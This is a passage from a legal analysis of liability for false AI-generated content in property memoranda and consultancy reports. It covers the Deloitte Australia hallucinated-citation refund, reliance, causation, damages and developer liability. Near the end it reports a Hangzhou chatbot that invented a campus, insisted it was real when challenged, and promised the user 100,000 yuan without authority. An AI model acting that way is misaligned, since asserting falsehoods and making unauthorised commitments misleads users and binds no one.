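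Neither test measured how often models get rents wrong, so a court would learn more from the firm's own tests on property documents. If the firm finds that 2% of rents are wrong, it knows about the risk and has to deal with it. Avoiding that knowledge by not testing would also be a failing, because the UKJT expects professionals to test.

In a speech to professional negligence lawyers, *Damned if you do and damned if you don't*, Vos (2024) asked how courts would decide that it was careful to use an AI that was 99% accurate but not one that was 95% accurate. He added that accuracy does not lie on a simple scale. One reason is that errors accumulate, so a model that is right about almost everything can still produce many documents that contain a mistake. Suppose a memorandum contains 40 figures and the model's errors are independent of each other. The chance that at least one figure is wrong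 is 87% if the model is 95% accurate per figure, 33% if it is 99% accurate, and about 4% if it is 99.9% accurate.

How much checking is reasonable depends on which figure the model might have got wrong, because some mistakes matter much more than others.

### The cost of checking the rent

In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. English judges weigh the same factors but do not usually put them into a formula.

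Suppose an analyst at the consultancy needs half an hour, costing £50, to find the lease and the latest rent review. If the rent is wrong and the buyer relies on it, the buyer overpays by £300,000. Even if only one memorandum in ten leads to a purchase, the average loss from a wrong rent is £30,000. The check is therefore worth making if the chance of an error is more than 1 in 600, so the consultancy could reasonably skip it only if the model were right about rents more than 99.8% of the time.

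These numbers are guesses, but the result does not depend much on them. If the check cost £500, it would still be worthwhile at any error rate above 1 in 60. A wrong number of parking spaces, however, might cost a buyer only £2,000. On the same assumption about purchases, a £50 check would be worthwhile only if the model got that number wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The operator of the website in version C could make a better argument about cost. It does not have the leases, and might have to spend £200 per building to obtain and read them, or £10m for 50,000 memoranda. If 2% of the rents are invented and 1% of those lead to an overpayment of £300,000, ten buyers lose £3m in total. Checking every lease would cost more than three times the losses it prevented.

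But the website could take a cheaper precaution and leave out any rent for which it has no document. It would lose little except some visitors who wanted a figure. If the website owes its readers a duty of care at all, it would struggle to explain why it printed an invented number when it could have printed "rent not known". The consultancy cannot use the argument about cost, because the client has already paid it to do the research.

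A firm may do all of this and still issue an incorrect rent figure, for instance if a well-tested tool misreads a badly scanned rent review and the managing agent's schedule contains the same mistake. Clyde & Co describe the medical equivalent, in which a doctor reasonably relies on a tool that turns out to be wrong. The doctor has breached no duty, so the claim against the doctor fails, and the patient has to consider suing the tool's developer or supplier.

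### Deloitte Australia

The best-documented example of a professional firm issuing false AI text comes from Australia. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that enforces the obligations of people on unemployment benefits. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025, and the department published it on 14 August, according to Region.

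Eight days later, a journalist asked the department about references that seemed wrong. The journalist's list is in emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom of information law. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed, and a 2012 article by Carolyn Adams that did not seem to exist. A fourth reference gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. Deloitte had cited it to support a point about software design, but Carney was writing about conditions on social security. Catching that error required reading the article, not just checking that it existed. According to Fortune (2025), the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

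Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) released. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. But just before issuing the report, Deloitte's staff also used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case, and gave it their source list and draft citations to complete in the required style. A model asked to complete a citation may invent a missing author, title or page number. The staff may not have seen the task as research, since it looks like clerical work.

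The tools were ChatGPT and Deloitte's own system, MyAssist, which ran partly on GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then more than two years old. Deloitte said it had trained its staff to review all output against source materials, and that they had reviewed MyAssist's output and corrected some errors but missed others.

Deloitte and its client department disagreed about when the firm had disclosed this use of AI. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the "nature and cause" of the errors. The client replied on 8 September that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never attributed them to generative AI. It added that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11. On 26 September, Deloitte sent a corrected report that recorded the agreed tool for analysing code in its methodology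 sections. The covering letter did not mention the use of AI for citations. Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

Deloitte repaid the instalment, about 22% of the contract price. A spokesperson for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations confirmed to CFO Dive that the refund was over A$97,000. In a letter of apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Further corrections followed in February 2026, according to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

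Deloitte and the department agreed the refund out of court, so no court ruled on whether Deloitte had been negligent. The refund was also part of a fee, not compensation for a loss the department had suffered by relying on the report. But the letters would be very useful to a claimant who had suffered such a loss. A firm's internal rules do not define reasonable care, but a firm will find it difficult to argue that a check was unnecessary when it had trained its staff to make it.

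Publicity about such errors makes similar ones easier to foresee. Deloitte allegedly cited fake studies under real researchers' names in a healthcare report for a Canadian province (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). In October 2026, the government of Western Australia told the firm to correct a report on merging three universities after "internet sleuths" (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Revise and resubmit*) found mistakes in it. The state had paid A$166,000 for the report and is seeking a refund (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). Some of the report's references were to sources that do not exist, and it gave a total of A$399m for two costs that add up to A$659m.

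A person could have made that addition error as easily as a model, and it hardly matters to the question of care which did, since anyone with a calculator could have found it. Deloitte disclosed in this report that it had used generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread, but the disclosure did not correct the total.

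## Reliance, causation and the amount of the loss

A defendant who carelessly issued a memorandum with a false rent figure owes the buyer damages only if the buyer relied on the figure and lost money as a result. Reliance concerns what the buyer did with the memorandum. Causation is harder to prove because it depends on what the buyer would have done if the defendant had behaved properly, which nobody can observe.

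### Acting on the statement

A buyer who never opened the memorandum did not rely on it, and neither did a buyer who trusted only their own inquiries. In *Attwood v Small* (1838), the buyers of a mining business sent their own agents to test the seller's exaggerated claims. The agents wrongly confirmed the claims, and the House of Lords held that the buyers had relied on the agents, not the seller.

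The false statement need not be the claimant's only reason for entering the transaction. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), company directors borrowed from the public, supposedly to expand the business but really to pay pressing debts. The lender who sued had also believed, through his own mistake, that he would have security over the company's property, and he admitted that he would not have lent without that belief. He still won, because the directors' lie was one of his reasons for lending.

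Suspicion does not rule out reliance either. In *Zurich v Hayward* (2016), an insurer settled an injury claim that it suspected was exaggerated, partly because it feared that a judge would believe the claimant. The Supreme Court let the insurer undo the settlement after proof of the fraud emerged. Likewise, a buyer could have relied on the memorandum while half suspecting that software had drafted it.

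Negligence also requires the reliance to be reasonable. The English tort of deceit does not, so the victim's gullibility is no defence. American fraud requires "justifiable" reliance, a lower standard than reasonableness. The US Supreme Court illustrated this standard in *Field v. Mans* (1995) with someone who buys land after the seller falsely says that it has no mortgage. The buyer can recover even though a visit to the public records office would have exposed the lie.

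A claim under the Misrepresentation Act depends mainly on whether the statement in fact influenced the particular buyer. In *Museprime v Adhill* (1990), auction particulars wrongly implied that the rents of three commercial properties were still open to review. The seller argued that no sensible bidder would have cared, but the High Court let the buyer cancel the purchase because the error had influenced its decision to buy.

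### When reliance is reasonable

CMS's *UKJT consultation* reports that the January 2026 draft made negligent misrepresentation depend on an assumption of responsibility and reasonable reliance. A court would consider how much money was at stake, what the buyer knew about property and how easily the buyer could have checked the figure. The last factor weighs against reasonable reliance on the rent figure, because a buyer's solicitor would normally obtain the lease before the buyer paid £2.0m for a let building.

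The client in version B has a good answer, since people hire a consultancy to avoid doing the research themselves. The buyer in version A can say that the seller had the lease and claimed to have researched the building. The reader in version C had no contract and no reason to think that the website's operator had seen the lease, and would find it hard to justify committing £2.0m on the basis of a free web page.

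Concealing the use of AI makes a buyer's reliance look more reasonable. A buyer who knows that a chatbot supplied the rent figure should also know that chatbots invent figures. A buyer who reads "by our research team" doesn't have that reason to doubt the figure, although a warning elsewhere in the document, or different rents on different pages, might give them one.

### Two counterfactuals

In a claim about the rent, the obvious comparison is with a memorandum that gave the correct figure. A buyer who wanted a 7% yield and saw a rent of £119,000 would have offered £1.7m. If the seller had refused, the buyer would have kept the money. Either way, the buyer would not have overpaid by £300,000. A spreadsheet from the time that divided £140,000 by 0.07 would be strong evidence of this. The claim would be much weaker if the buyer had planned to demolish the building and would have paid £2.0m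 whatever the rent was.

A buyer who sues in deceit does not have to prove what they would have done if they had known the correct figure. In *Downs v Chappell* (1996), the buyers of a bookshop had seen false profit figures, and the trial judge was not satisfied that the true figures would have put them off. The Court of Appeal held that they had proved enough by showing that the false figures induced them to buy.

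A claim about nondisclosure alone needs a different comparison. If the only wrong was the failure to say that AI wrote the memorandum, correcting it leaves every other word in place. The buyer would have received the same document, still giving the rent as £140,000, with a notice that a machine had written it. The buyer might then have:

- paid £2.0m anyway, in which case the nondisclosure caused no loss;
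- checked the lease, found the real rent and paid £1.7m, in which case it caused the £300,000 overpayment;
- insisted on £50,000 off the price because of the uncertainty, in which case it caused a loss of £50,000;
- refused to buy at all.

The buyer would have to prove that one of the last three possibilities was more likely than the first. A label does not reveal the true rent, so the buyer would have to show that it would have made them suspicious enough to act, and that acting would have changed the price or stopped the deal.

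A buyer who makes both claims and testifies that they would have checked anything written by AI will also have to explain why they did not check a £2.0m purchase against the lease anyway. Stressing how careful they would have been if the text had been labelled may make their failure to check look more careless.

American securities law sometimes relieves investors of the burden of proving reliance. In *Affiliated Ute Citizens v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that investors whose case was mainly about a failure to disclose did not have to prove it if the undisclosed facts were material. But they must still show an omission that the law treats as wrongful, and after *Macquarie* a pure omission is not enough under Rule 10b-5(b).

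### Experiments on labels

Whether a label would have changed the buyer's behaviour is partly an empirical question. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

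The labels made no significant difference. Support in the AI-label group ended 0.11 points higher than in the unlabelled group (95% CI −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points lower than in the human-label group (95% CI −2.89 to 0.80). The unlabelled message resembles one from a firm that stays silent about its use of AI, and the human-labelled message resembles one that a firm credits to a research team. Even a 2.89-point reduction would be less than a third of the message's effect. In the AI-label group, 94.6% believed that AI had written the message, so the result cannot be explained by readers missing the label.

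When the message had no label, 39% of readers thought a person had written it, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. This counts against a claimant's argument that readers naturally assume unlabelled text has a human author, though these readers were judging an anonymous message, not a document on a firm's letterhead.

Disclosure has a stronger effect on trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested how disclosing AI use affects trust in the person who used it, across tasks from writing to analysis and art. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell consistently over 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The researchers also found that trust fell even more when somebody else exposed the AI use. This should make judges cautious about a buyer's evidence, because anger at discovering a secret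 is a poor guide to how the buyer would have reacted to disclosure at the start.

Readers who trust content less because AI generated it may still make the same decision. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave 3,861 randomly sampled British adults a news article about universal basic income. A notice that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also made readers less interested in the policy, but did not detectably change their support for it. An earlier review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), also found mixed results. In one study it covers, readers rated a source as less competent once they knew it was AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

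An AI label may even mislead readers. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people social media posts about science and found that an AI label made them believe true posts less and false posts more. If the same is true of property memoranda, a label could have made the invented rent more convincing.

### Experiments with investors

*Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024) studied investment forecasts, which are closer to a £2.0m purchase than political messages and science posts are. The first of its four experiments involved 1,800 Americans with investment experience. They predicted the S&P 500's return over the next year (the index tracks large American companies), and their average prediction was 8.29%. They then read a forecast of 5%, attributed to Goldman Sachs analysts, to analysts using AI tools, or to an AI model alone, and could revise their own.

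Participants moved roughly halfway towards the human analysts' forecast, and significantly less far when the analysts had used AI. They rated the forecast by AI alone as the least credible. In a later experiment, 600 people read the forecast before learning its source, and the AI forecast lost credibility once they learned it. These results help a claimant more than Gallegos and colleagues' do, since the label changed a number that investors use. But forecasting requires judgement, and an investor who trusts AI less to predict the stock market might still trust it to copy a rent from a lease.

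Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, tested the effects of labels and writing style separately. They wrote each piece of advice in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner and an online forum, keeping the facts and the recommendation the same. Their 285 American participants saw the advice with a correct label, a false label or no label. AI-style advice scored 0.42 standard deviations higher with a false human label than with no label, both on overall quality and on how well it suited the person's situation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the falsely labelled version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the unlabelled version about 62% of the time.

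A false byline can therefore make machine-written financial advice look better. But an accurate AI label raised the suitability rating almost as much, by 0.40, and neither kind of label significantly changed how far readers said they would trust or follow AI-style advice. Participants were also judging advice to a fictional person, with no money at stake.

People act on AI investment advice, at least in part. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each then received either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated recommendation. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. The experiment did not vary how the advice was labelled, so it cannot measure the effect of disclosure. It suggests that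 a buyer who followed AI-generated advice only partly would be fairly typical.

The largest effect comes from a study of people spending real money. In August 2023 Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new projects, began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) compared 35,832 projects from the year before and the year after. After the change, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers, relative to other projects.

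Wang and Liang attribute the fall to disclosure, but they identified AI projects by keyword search. The search found about 5,300 projects over the two years, including products that contain AI, while only 1,220 projects disclosed using AI. Public attitudes to AI products may also have changed during that year for other reasons. The study is better evidence that disclosure can deter buyers of creative work, who pay partly for human effort, than that it would deter a property investor.

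### From the average reader to one buyer

Even a perfect experiment would measure a label's effect on a group, but the court has to decide whether a label would have changed one claimant's behaviour. Suppose a study of property investors found that 30% check the rent when a memorandum has no label and 40% do when it has one. The claimant is one of the 70 in every 100 who did not check, and only 10 of those 70 would have checked because of a label (assuming that it never makes anyone less careful). On these figures alone, there is a 14% chance that a label would have made the claimant check, and the claim fails because the chance must exceed 50%. To reach that threshold, the label would have to raise the share who check from 30% to more than 65%. None of the experiments found an effect close to that size.

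An average effect near zero does not defeat the claim either, because some people may still react strongly, or opposite reactions may cancel out. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, older readers responded about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. A particular buyer may distrust AI more than any group in a study.

The buyer's own records should therefore count for much more than the experiments. A written policy against relying on AI research would help, or evidence that the buyer had checked the figures in other labelled documents. A condition in the buyer's loan requiring a named surveyor to confirm the rent would be better still, because it does not depend on the buyer's memory. The experiments are more useful for judging whether authorship would matter to a reasonable reader, which is part of the American test of materiality.

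### How much of the £500,000 the buyer recovers

Even if the buyer proves that the false rent figure led to the purchase, English negligence law usually awards less than the whole £500,000 loss. In one sense the figure caused all of it, because without the figure the buyer would not have owned the building at that price when the market fell.

The House of Lords established the limit in *SAAMCO* (1996), a group of appeals by lenders against careless valuers. In one, a bank lent £1.75m on a property valued at £2.5m but worth at most £1.85m. The bank lost about £1.3m after the market fell, but could recover no more than the amount of the overvaluation. Lord Hoffmann compared the valuer to a doctor who carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is fit. The mountaineer goes on an expedition and suffers an injury unrelated to his knee. The doctor is not liable, even though the mountaineer would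 have stayed at home if the advice had been right.

Courts often tested this by asking whether the claimant would have suffered the same loss if the information had been true. After *MBS v Grant Thornton*, that test is only a cross-check. Addleshaw Goddard's *A purposeful duty of care* explains that it cannot replace the main question of whether the loss came from a risk the adviser had taken responsibility for. Here that risk was overpaying, so a negligent consultancy would be liable for the £300,000 but not the £200,000 fall in the market.

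The cross-check gives a slightly lower figure, £265,000. The fall from £1.7m to £1.5m was about 12%. A building that really earned £140,000 would have fallen by the same proportion, from £2.0m to about £1.765m, so £235,000 of the buyer's £500,000 loss would have happened anyway. A court would probably still award £300,000, because the buyer was already worse off by that amount on the day of the purchase.

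The buyer might also recover the market loss if the consultancy had a wider task. *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (Maynard-Connor and Wildridge, 2021) explains that, under *SAAMCO*, someone who had to "advise" on the whole decision was responsible for all the loss it caused, whereas someone who only supplied information was not. The Supreme Court now looks at the purpose of the work instead of choosing between those two labels. If the buyer had asked whether to invest in offices at all, and the consultancy had replied with an invented market forecast, the £200,000 could well fall within the scope of its duty.

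### Deceit, section 2(1) and the American rule

Claimants can recover more for deceit, as the House of Lords' decision in *Smith New Court Securities Ltd. v. Citibank N.A.* (1997) shows. Smith bought about 28 million shares in Ferranti, an electronics company, at 82.25p each after a broker lied about rival bidders. Neither side knew that Ferranti was itself the victim of a huge, unrelated fraud, and the shares collapsed when this came out. The Court of Appeal valued the shares at 78p each at the date of purchase, ignoring the undiscovered fraud, which made the damages about £1.2m. The House of Lords restored the trial judge's award of about £10.8m.

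Vos (2021) repeats the rules from that case in *Glossop Cartons and Print Ltd v. Contact (Print & Packaging) Ltd*. The fraudster must compensate the buyer for all damage flowing directly from the purchase, even if unforeseeable. The buyer must give credit for any benefit received, normally including the property's market value at the date of purchase, but a court can use a later value if the earlier one would leave the buyer undercompensated. Lord Steyn also rejected an argument that the fraudster could deduct whatever the buyer would have lost had the lie been true. Under *SAAMCO*, a careless defendant can use much the same argument to exclude the market fall.

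The buyer of the building could therefore claim up to £500,000 in deceit, less any net rent. Whether the buyer recovers the full amount depends on why they kept the building while prices fell. The first quarter's rent would be £29,750 instead of £35,000, so the buyer ought to notice the problem within three months. If £120,000 of the fall came before the buyer could reasonably have resold, and the other £80,000 came while the buyer held out for a better price, the damages would be nearer £420,000. The buyers in *Downs v Chappell* paid £120,000 for a bookshop and later turned down offers of £76,000. They recovered the £44,000 difference but not what they lost by waiting.

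While *Royscot* remains good law, damages under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act are the same £500,000, so a merely careless seller could owe £200,000 more than a careless consultancy. In *Smith New Court*, Lord Steyn left open whether *Royscot* was right, and a seller facing that difference would have good reason to ask the Supreme Court to overrule it.

American courts commonly use the out-of-pocket rule, which awards the difference between what the claimant paid and the value of what they received. For this building, that is £300,000. Many states also let fraud victims claim the benefit of the bargain, which is the difference between the property's value as described and its real value. The two measures give the same figure here because the buyer paid exactly what the building would have been worth with the stated rent. If it would have been worth £2.1m, the benefit of the bargain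 would be £400,000. The Restatement allows benefit-of-the-bargain damages for fraud but not for negligent misrepresentation.

Both rules usually exclude the £200,000. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the US Supreme Court required investors suing for securities fraud to show that the misstatement, rather than some other change in the market, caused their loss. A defrauded American buyer may therefore recover less compensation than an English one, although many states add punitive damages.

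### The buyer's own carelessness

If the buyer was careless too, an English court can reduce the damages under the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945, whereas unreasonable reliance defeats a negligence claim altogether. A judge might accept that it was generally reasonable to trust a consultancy's figure, but think that a buyer who had the lease in their inbox should have opened it.

Mishcon de Reya report that the UKJT's final statement added a discussion of this defence. Its example is a driver who follows an AI tool's route despite knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists. According to Enyo Law, the statement says commercial users are more likely than others to be found careless, and a property investor would be a commercial user. But the driver in the example knew about both the AI and the hazard, while someone reading a memorandum without being told that AI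 wrote it may have known about neither.

If the judge assesses the buyer's share of the blame at 25%, a negligence award of £300,000 falls to £225,000. In *MBS*, the building society lost half of its damages because of its own negligence (Conventus Law, 2021).

The award can depend on whether the court deducts for the claimant's carelessness before or after applying the limit on damages. In *Platform Home Loans v Oyston Shipways* (2000), a lender had lost £611,748, the valuer had overvalued the property by £500,000, and the lender was 20% to blame because of its imprudent lending. The House of Lords deducted the 20% from the whole loss and awarded £489,398, which was below the £500,000 limit. By that method the buyer of the building would get £375,000 (75% of £500,000), reduced to the £300,000 limit, so the buyer's carelessness would not affect the award. That method fits a buyer who ignored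 warnings about the market, but a buyer who failed to check the rent contributed directly to the overpayment, so the 25% should probably be deducted from the £300,000.

A court can reduce damages under section 2(1) too, at least if the seller was also negligent at common law, but it does not have to. In *Gran Gelato v Richcliff* (1992), the High Court refused a reduction because the defendant had intended the claimant to rely on its answers. The seller of the building also intended the buyer to rely on what it said.

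Damages for deceit cannot be reduced because the claimant was careless. The shippers in *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002) presented a falsely dated document to obtain payment from a bank. The bank paid despite other defects in the paperwork, then made a false statement of its own to recover the money from another bank. The House of Lords still refused to reduce its damages. The 1945 Act applies only where the claimant's carelessness would once have been a defence at common law, and it had never been a defence to fraud. The rule also has a moral justification, because a liar could otherwise profit from the victim's willingness to believe the lie.

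The table assumes that the whole market fall flowed from the purchase, and ignores rent received, costs and interest.

| Claim | Before reduction | With the buyer 25% to blame |
|---|---|---|
| **English negligence** | £300,000 | £225,000 |
| **Section 2(1), following *Royscot*** | £500,000 | £375,000, if the court makes a reduction |
| **English deceit** | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| **US negligent misrepresentation** | £300,000 | £225,000 in many states |
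| **US fraud, out-of-pocket rule** | £300,000 | Usually £300,000 |

The Restatement would bar a careless buyer's negligence claim completely, but many states now reduce the damages instead.

### When several people passed on the figure

False text often passes through several people or companies before it reaches the person it harms. Suppose a data company's model generates the false £140,000 figure, the seller's agent copies it into a brochure, and the consultancy copies it from the brochure into the memorandum. Under the usual "but for" test, the buyer must show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's wrong. Each of the three steps meets this test if the buyer saw only the memorandum and nobody else would have supplied the figure.

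That does not make all three liable. The data company may have owed this buyer no duty, for the same reasons as the website in version C. Someone in the chain might also have discovered the real rent and passed on the false figure anyway, and a court could then treat that deliberate act as the cause of the loss. The machine's involvement is less likely to free anyone from liability. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that the UKJT compares an autonomous system to a child, whose actions do not usually break the chain of causation.

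The "but for" test works badly when the buyer consulted several sources. Suppose the buyer's policy is to accept a rent if two sources confirm it, and three firms each carelessly supply the same invented figure. Each firm can truthfully say that the buyer would have gone ahead without its figure. If that argument succeeded for all three, the buyer would recover nothing.

English law deals with this through the principle of material contribution to damage. According to Mishcon de Reya, the principle applies where several parties in breach of duty contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient on its own. Each party's material contribution is then enough to establish causation. The UKJT sees no reason in principle why this should not apply to AI. The three firms fit the description.

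A buyer's claim is less certain if two sources gave the same false rent and either one would have been enough to persuade the buyer. Mills & Reeve describe the principle more broadly, as covering wrongdoers who each contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway, which would include this case. It would be odd if the buyer lost the claim because two firms had been careless instead of one. The problem hardly arises in deceit, because the lie only has to be one of the reasons for the purchase.

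Another exception comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), in which workers had developed an asbestos-related cancer after several employers exposed them to the dust. Scientific evidence could not establish whose dust was responsible, so the House of Lords accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. Mandagere reports the UKJT's suggestion that the "black box" nature of AI might similarly lead a court to take a different approach to causation. The buyer of the building should not need this, because only the buyer's own decision has to be explained, not why the model produced the figure of £140,000.

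The model's workings matter if the firm was careless in setting it up. Suppose the consultancy failed to instruct the model to leave unknown rents blank, and argues that the model would have invented one anyway. An expert could run the same model 200 times with the instruction and count the invented rents. The UKJT had this kind of experiment in mind for filling gaps in the evidence. If the consultancy carelessly kept no record of which model or prompt it used, the court may view the buyer's evidence generously and the consultancy's critically. Mandagere traces this approach to *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010).

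If two defendants are liable under English law for the same £300,000 loss, the buyer can recover all of it from either, but only once. The one that pays can then claim a share from the other under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, as Shoosmiths' *New tech old law* notes. If the court held the consultancy 60% responsible and the seller's agent 40%, their final shares would be £180,000 and £120,000. If the agent were insolvent, the consultancy would bear the full £300,000.

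Australia and many American states often put that risk on the claimant instead, by limiting each careless defendant's liability to its own share of the loss. Under that rule, the buyer would get £180,000 from the consultancy and nothing from the insolvent agent, so it is more important to find every solvent firm that handled the figure.

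## Claims against the company that built the model

If the consultancy and the seller's agent are both insolvent, the buyer may consider suing the developer, the company that built the model or the application that wrote the memorandum. In law, this claim is usually much weaker than one against the issuer. The developer may, however, be one of the richest companies in the world, and suing it can seem fairer than suing a small firm that trusted its software, because the software produced the false figure.

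### Why the developer is harder to reach

The buyer in version B has no contract with the developer and may never have heard of it. The false rent figure was the consultancy's statement, and the UKJT doubts that a court would treat it as the developer's too. The developer also knew nothing about this purchase, and a duty to protect someone from purely financial loss normally depends on knowing something about that person and the deal.

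Carelessness is also harder to prove against the developer, which never had the lease that the consultancy could have checked. The buyer would have to show a fault in how the developer trained or tested a general-purpose system, and then show that a better method would have prevented this particular error. The developer holds most of the evidence, and it can point out that its competitors' models also produce invented facts.

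The developer will also say that it expected the consultancy to check the memorandum. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said that ginger beer containing a snail had made her ill. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes a duty to the consumer if nobody is likely to examine the goods before they arrive. The café could not see into the opaque bottle, whereas a consultancy can read a whole memorandum before sending it out. The woman's alleged illness also gave her a stronger claim than a buyer who has only lost money.

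The position is different if the buyer typed the question into the developer's own chatbot. No consultancy is involved, and the buyer has probably agreed to the developer's terms of use, which may amount to a contract. Two of the cases below, from China and California, began this way.

### General-purpose models and narrow tools

The UKJT distinguishes between developers according to how specialised their products are. According to Whittaker, the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which other firms build products) is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee or that nobody had tested enough. People use such models for so many things that a claimant may struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen a particular use.

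The drafters use their radiologist example again to illustrate the narrow kind of duty. According to A&O Shearman, the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make errors, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm.

Suppose, similarly, that a company sells surveyors a tool that reads leases and reports the rent. It knows who its customers are and how much money a wrong rent could cost. But unlike the patient, who suffers a physical injury, the buyer of the building suffers only financial loss, so foreseeability is not enough to support a claim. The company must also have accepted some responsibility to the surveyors' clients. It might have done so if the tool produced a "verified rent" certificate for surveyors to pass on to investors. Without anything like that,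 a court could well hold that the company had dealt only with the surveyors.

The difficulty of detecting errors also matters less here, because a surveyor can find a wrong rent by reading one lease. But if the tool has processed 3,000 leases in a fortnight, nobody will reread them all, and the surveyor's position becomes more like the radiologist's.

The developer of the underlying model has a better defence, but it may weaken over time. Writing about property is now an ordinary use of a language model, and a developer that advertises its model to property investors can hardly claim that it did not foresee the model being used to write a property memorandum. The UKJT's conclusion concerns uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested, so it helps a developer less with uses that it foresaw and promoted.

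Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UKJT's view, in its final statement, that it is "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm that an AI causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Freshfields place this passage in the UKJT's discussion of causation, which concerns whether the AI's own act breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. A buyer who has lost only money must still establish a duty of care before reaching that issue. Read without that context, the passage would cover almost every invented rent, since everyone knows that models invent things.

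The drafters' comparison with a knife manufacturer, who is not generally liable for stabbings, has little to do with the buyer's case. The comparison concerns deliberate misuse by criminals, whereas nobody misused the model that generated the false rent figure.

The UKJT also suggests that an application developer is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has already issued updates to deal with risks. This surprised A&O Shearman, because it appears to penalise developers for being helpful. The UKJT relies on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal let a claim go to trial because it was arguable that developers who controlled and corrected bitcoin's software owed duties to owners whose coins had been stolen. The court did not decide whether those duties existed. A&O Shearman think the incentive not to issue updates will do little harm in practice, because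 a developer that leaves a known fault in place is more likely to face a claim and is more exposed if a court does find a duty.

### When the issuer passes the claim back

If the consultancy is solvent and pays the buyer £300,000, it will want to recover some of that from the developer. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 allows this only if the developer was also liable to the buyer for the same loss. If the developer owed the buyer no duty, the consultancy has to rely on its own contract with the developer.

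The consultancy may recover little under that contract. If the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's subscription fees of £6,000, the consultancy recovers 2% of what it paid out, unless it can persuade a court that the cap is unreasonable. A company that builds an application on somebody else's model can owe its customers more than it can recover from the model's developer, a position A&O Shearman call the "squeezed middle". If it accepts liability to a customer of up to £250,000 but can recover no more than £10,000 from the developer, it may have to bear the other £240,000 itself.

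A promising alternative is to sue over what the developer said about its product. For example, its sales staff might have persuaded the consultancy to sign the contract by saying that the tool was right about rents 99.9% of the time, when the developer's own tests showed 95%. Attribution would not be a problem because people made the false statement, and section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act would require the developer to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe it. A&O Shearman report the UKJT's view that a provider may also be making implied representations about how it developed and tested the tool, or how accurate the tool is, even if it openly labels text as AI output.

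### The Hangzhou chatbot ruling

The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in favour of a chatbot's developer in December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes the case as the first in China on a provider's liability for hallucinations. (A different Hangzhou court decided the case about fake product posts.) The full judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, so public information about it comes largely from the court's own announcement.

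The user, a man surnamed Liang, had asked the chatbot about a university. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the chatbot described a campus that did not exist and insisted that it was real when he objected. After Liang produced evidence, the chatbot said it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

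The court held that the promise did not bind the developer. An AI is not a person in Chinese law, so it could not make a promise of its own. It was also not the developer's agent, representative or messenger, and nothing suggested that the developer had set it up to offer compensation. The court added that Liang could not reasonably have relied on the promise because such systems are unpredictable.

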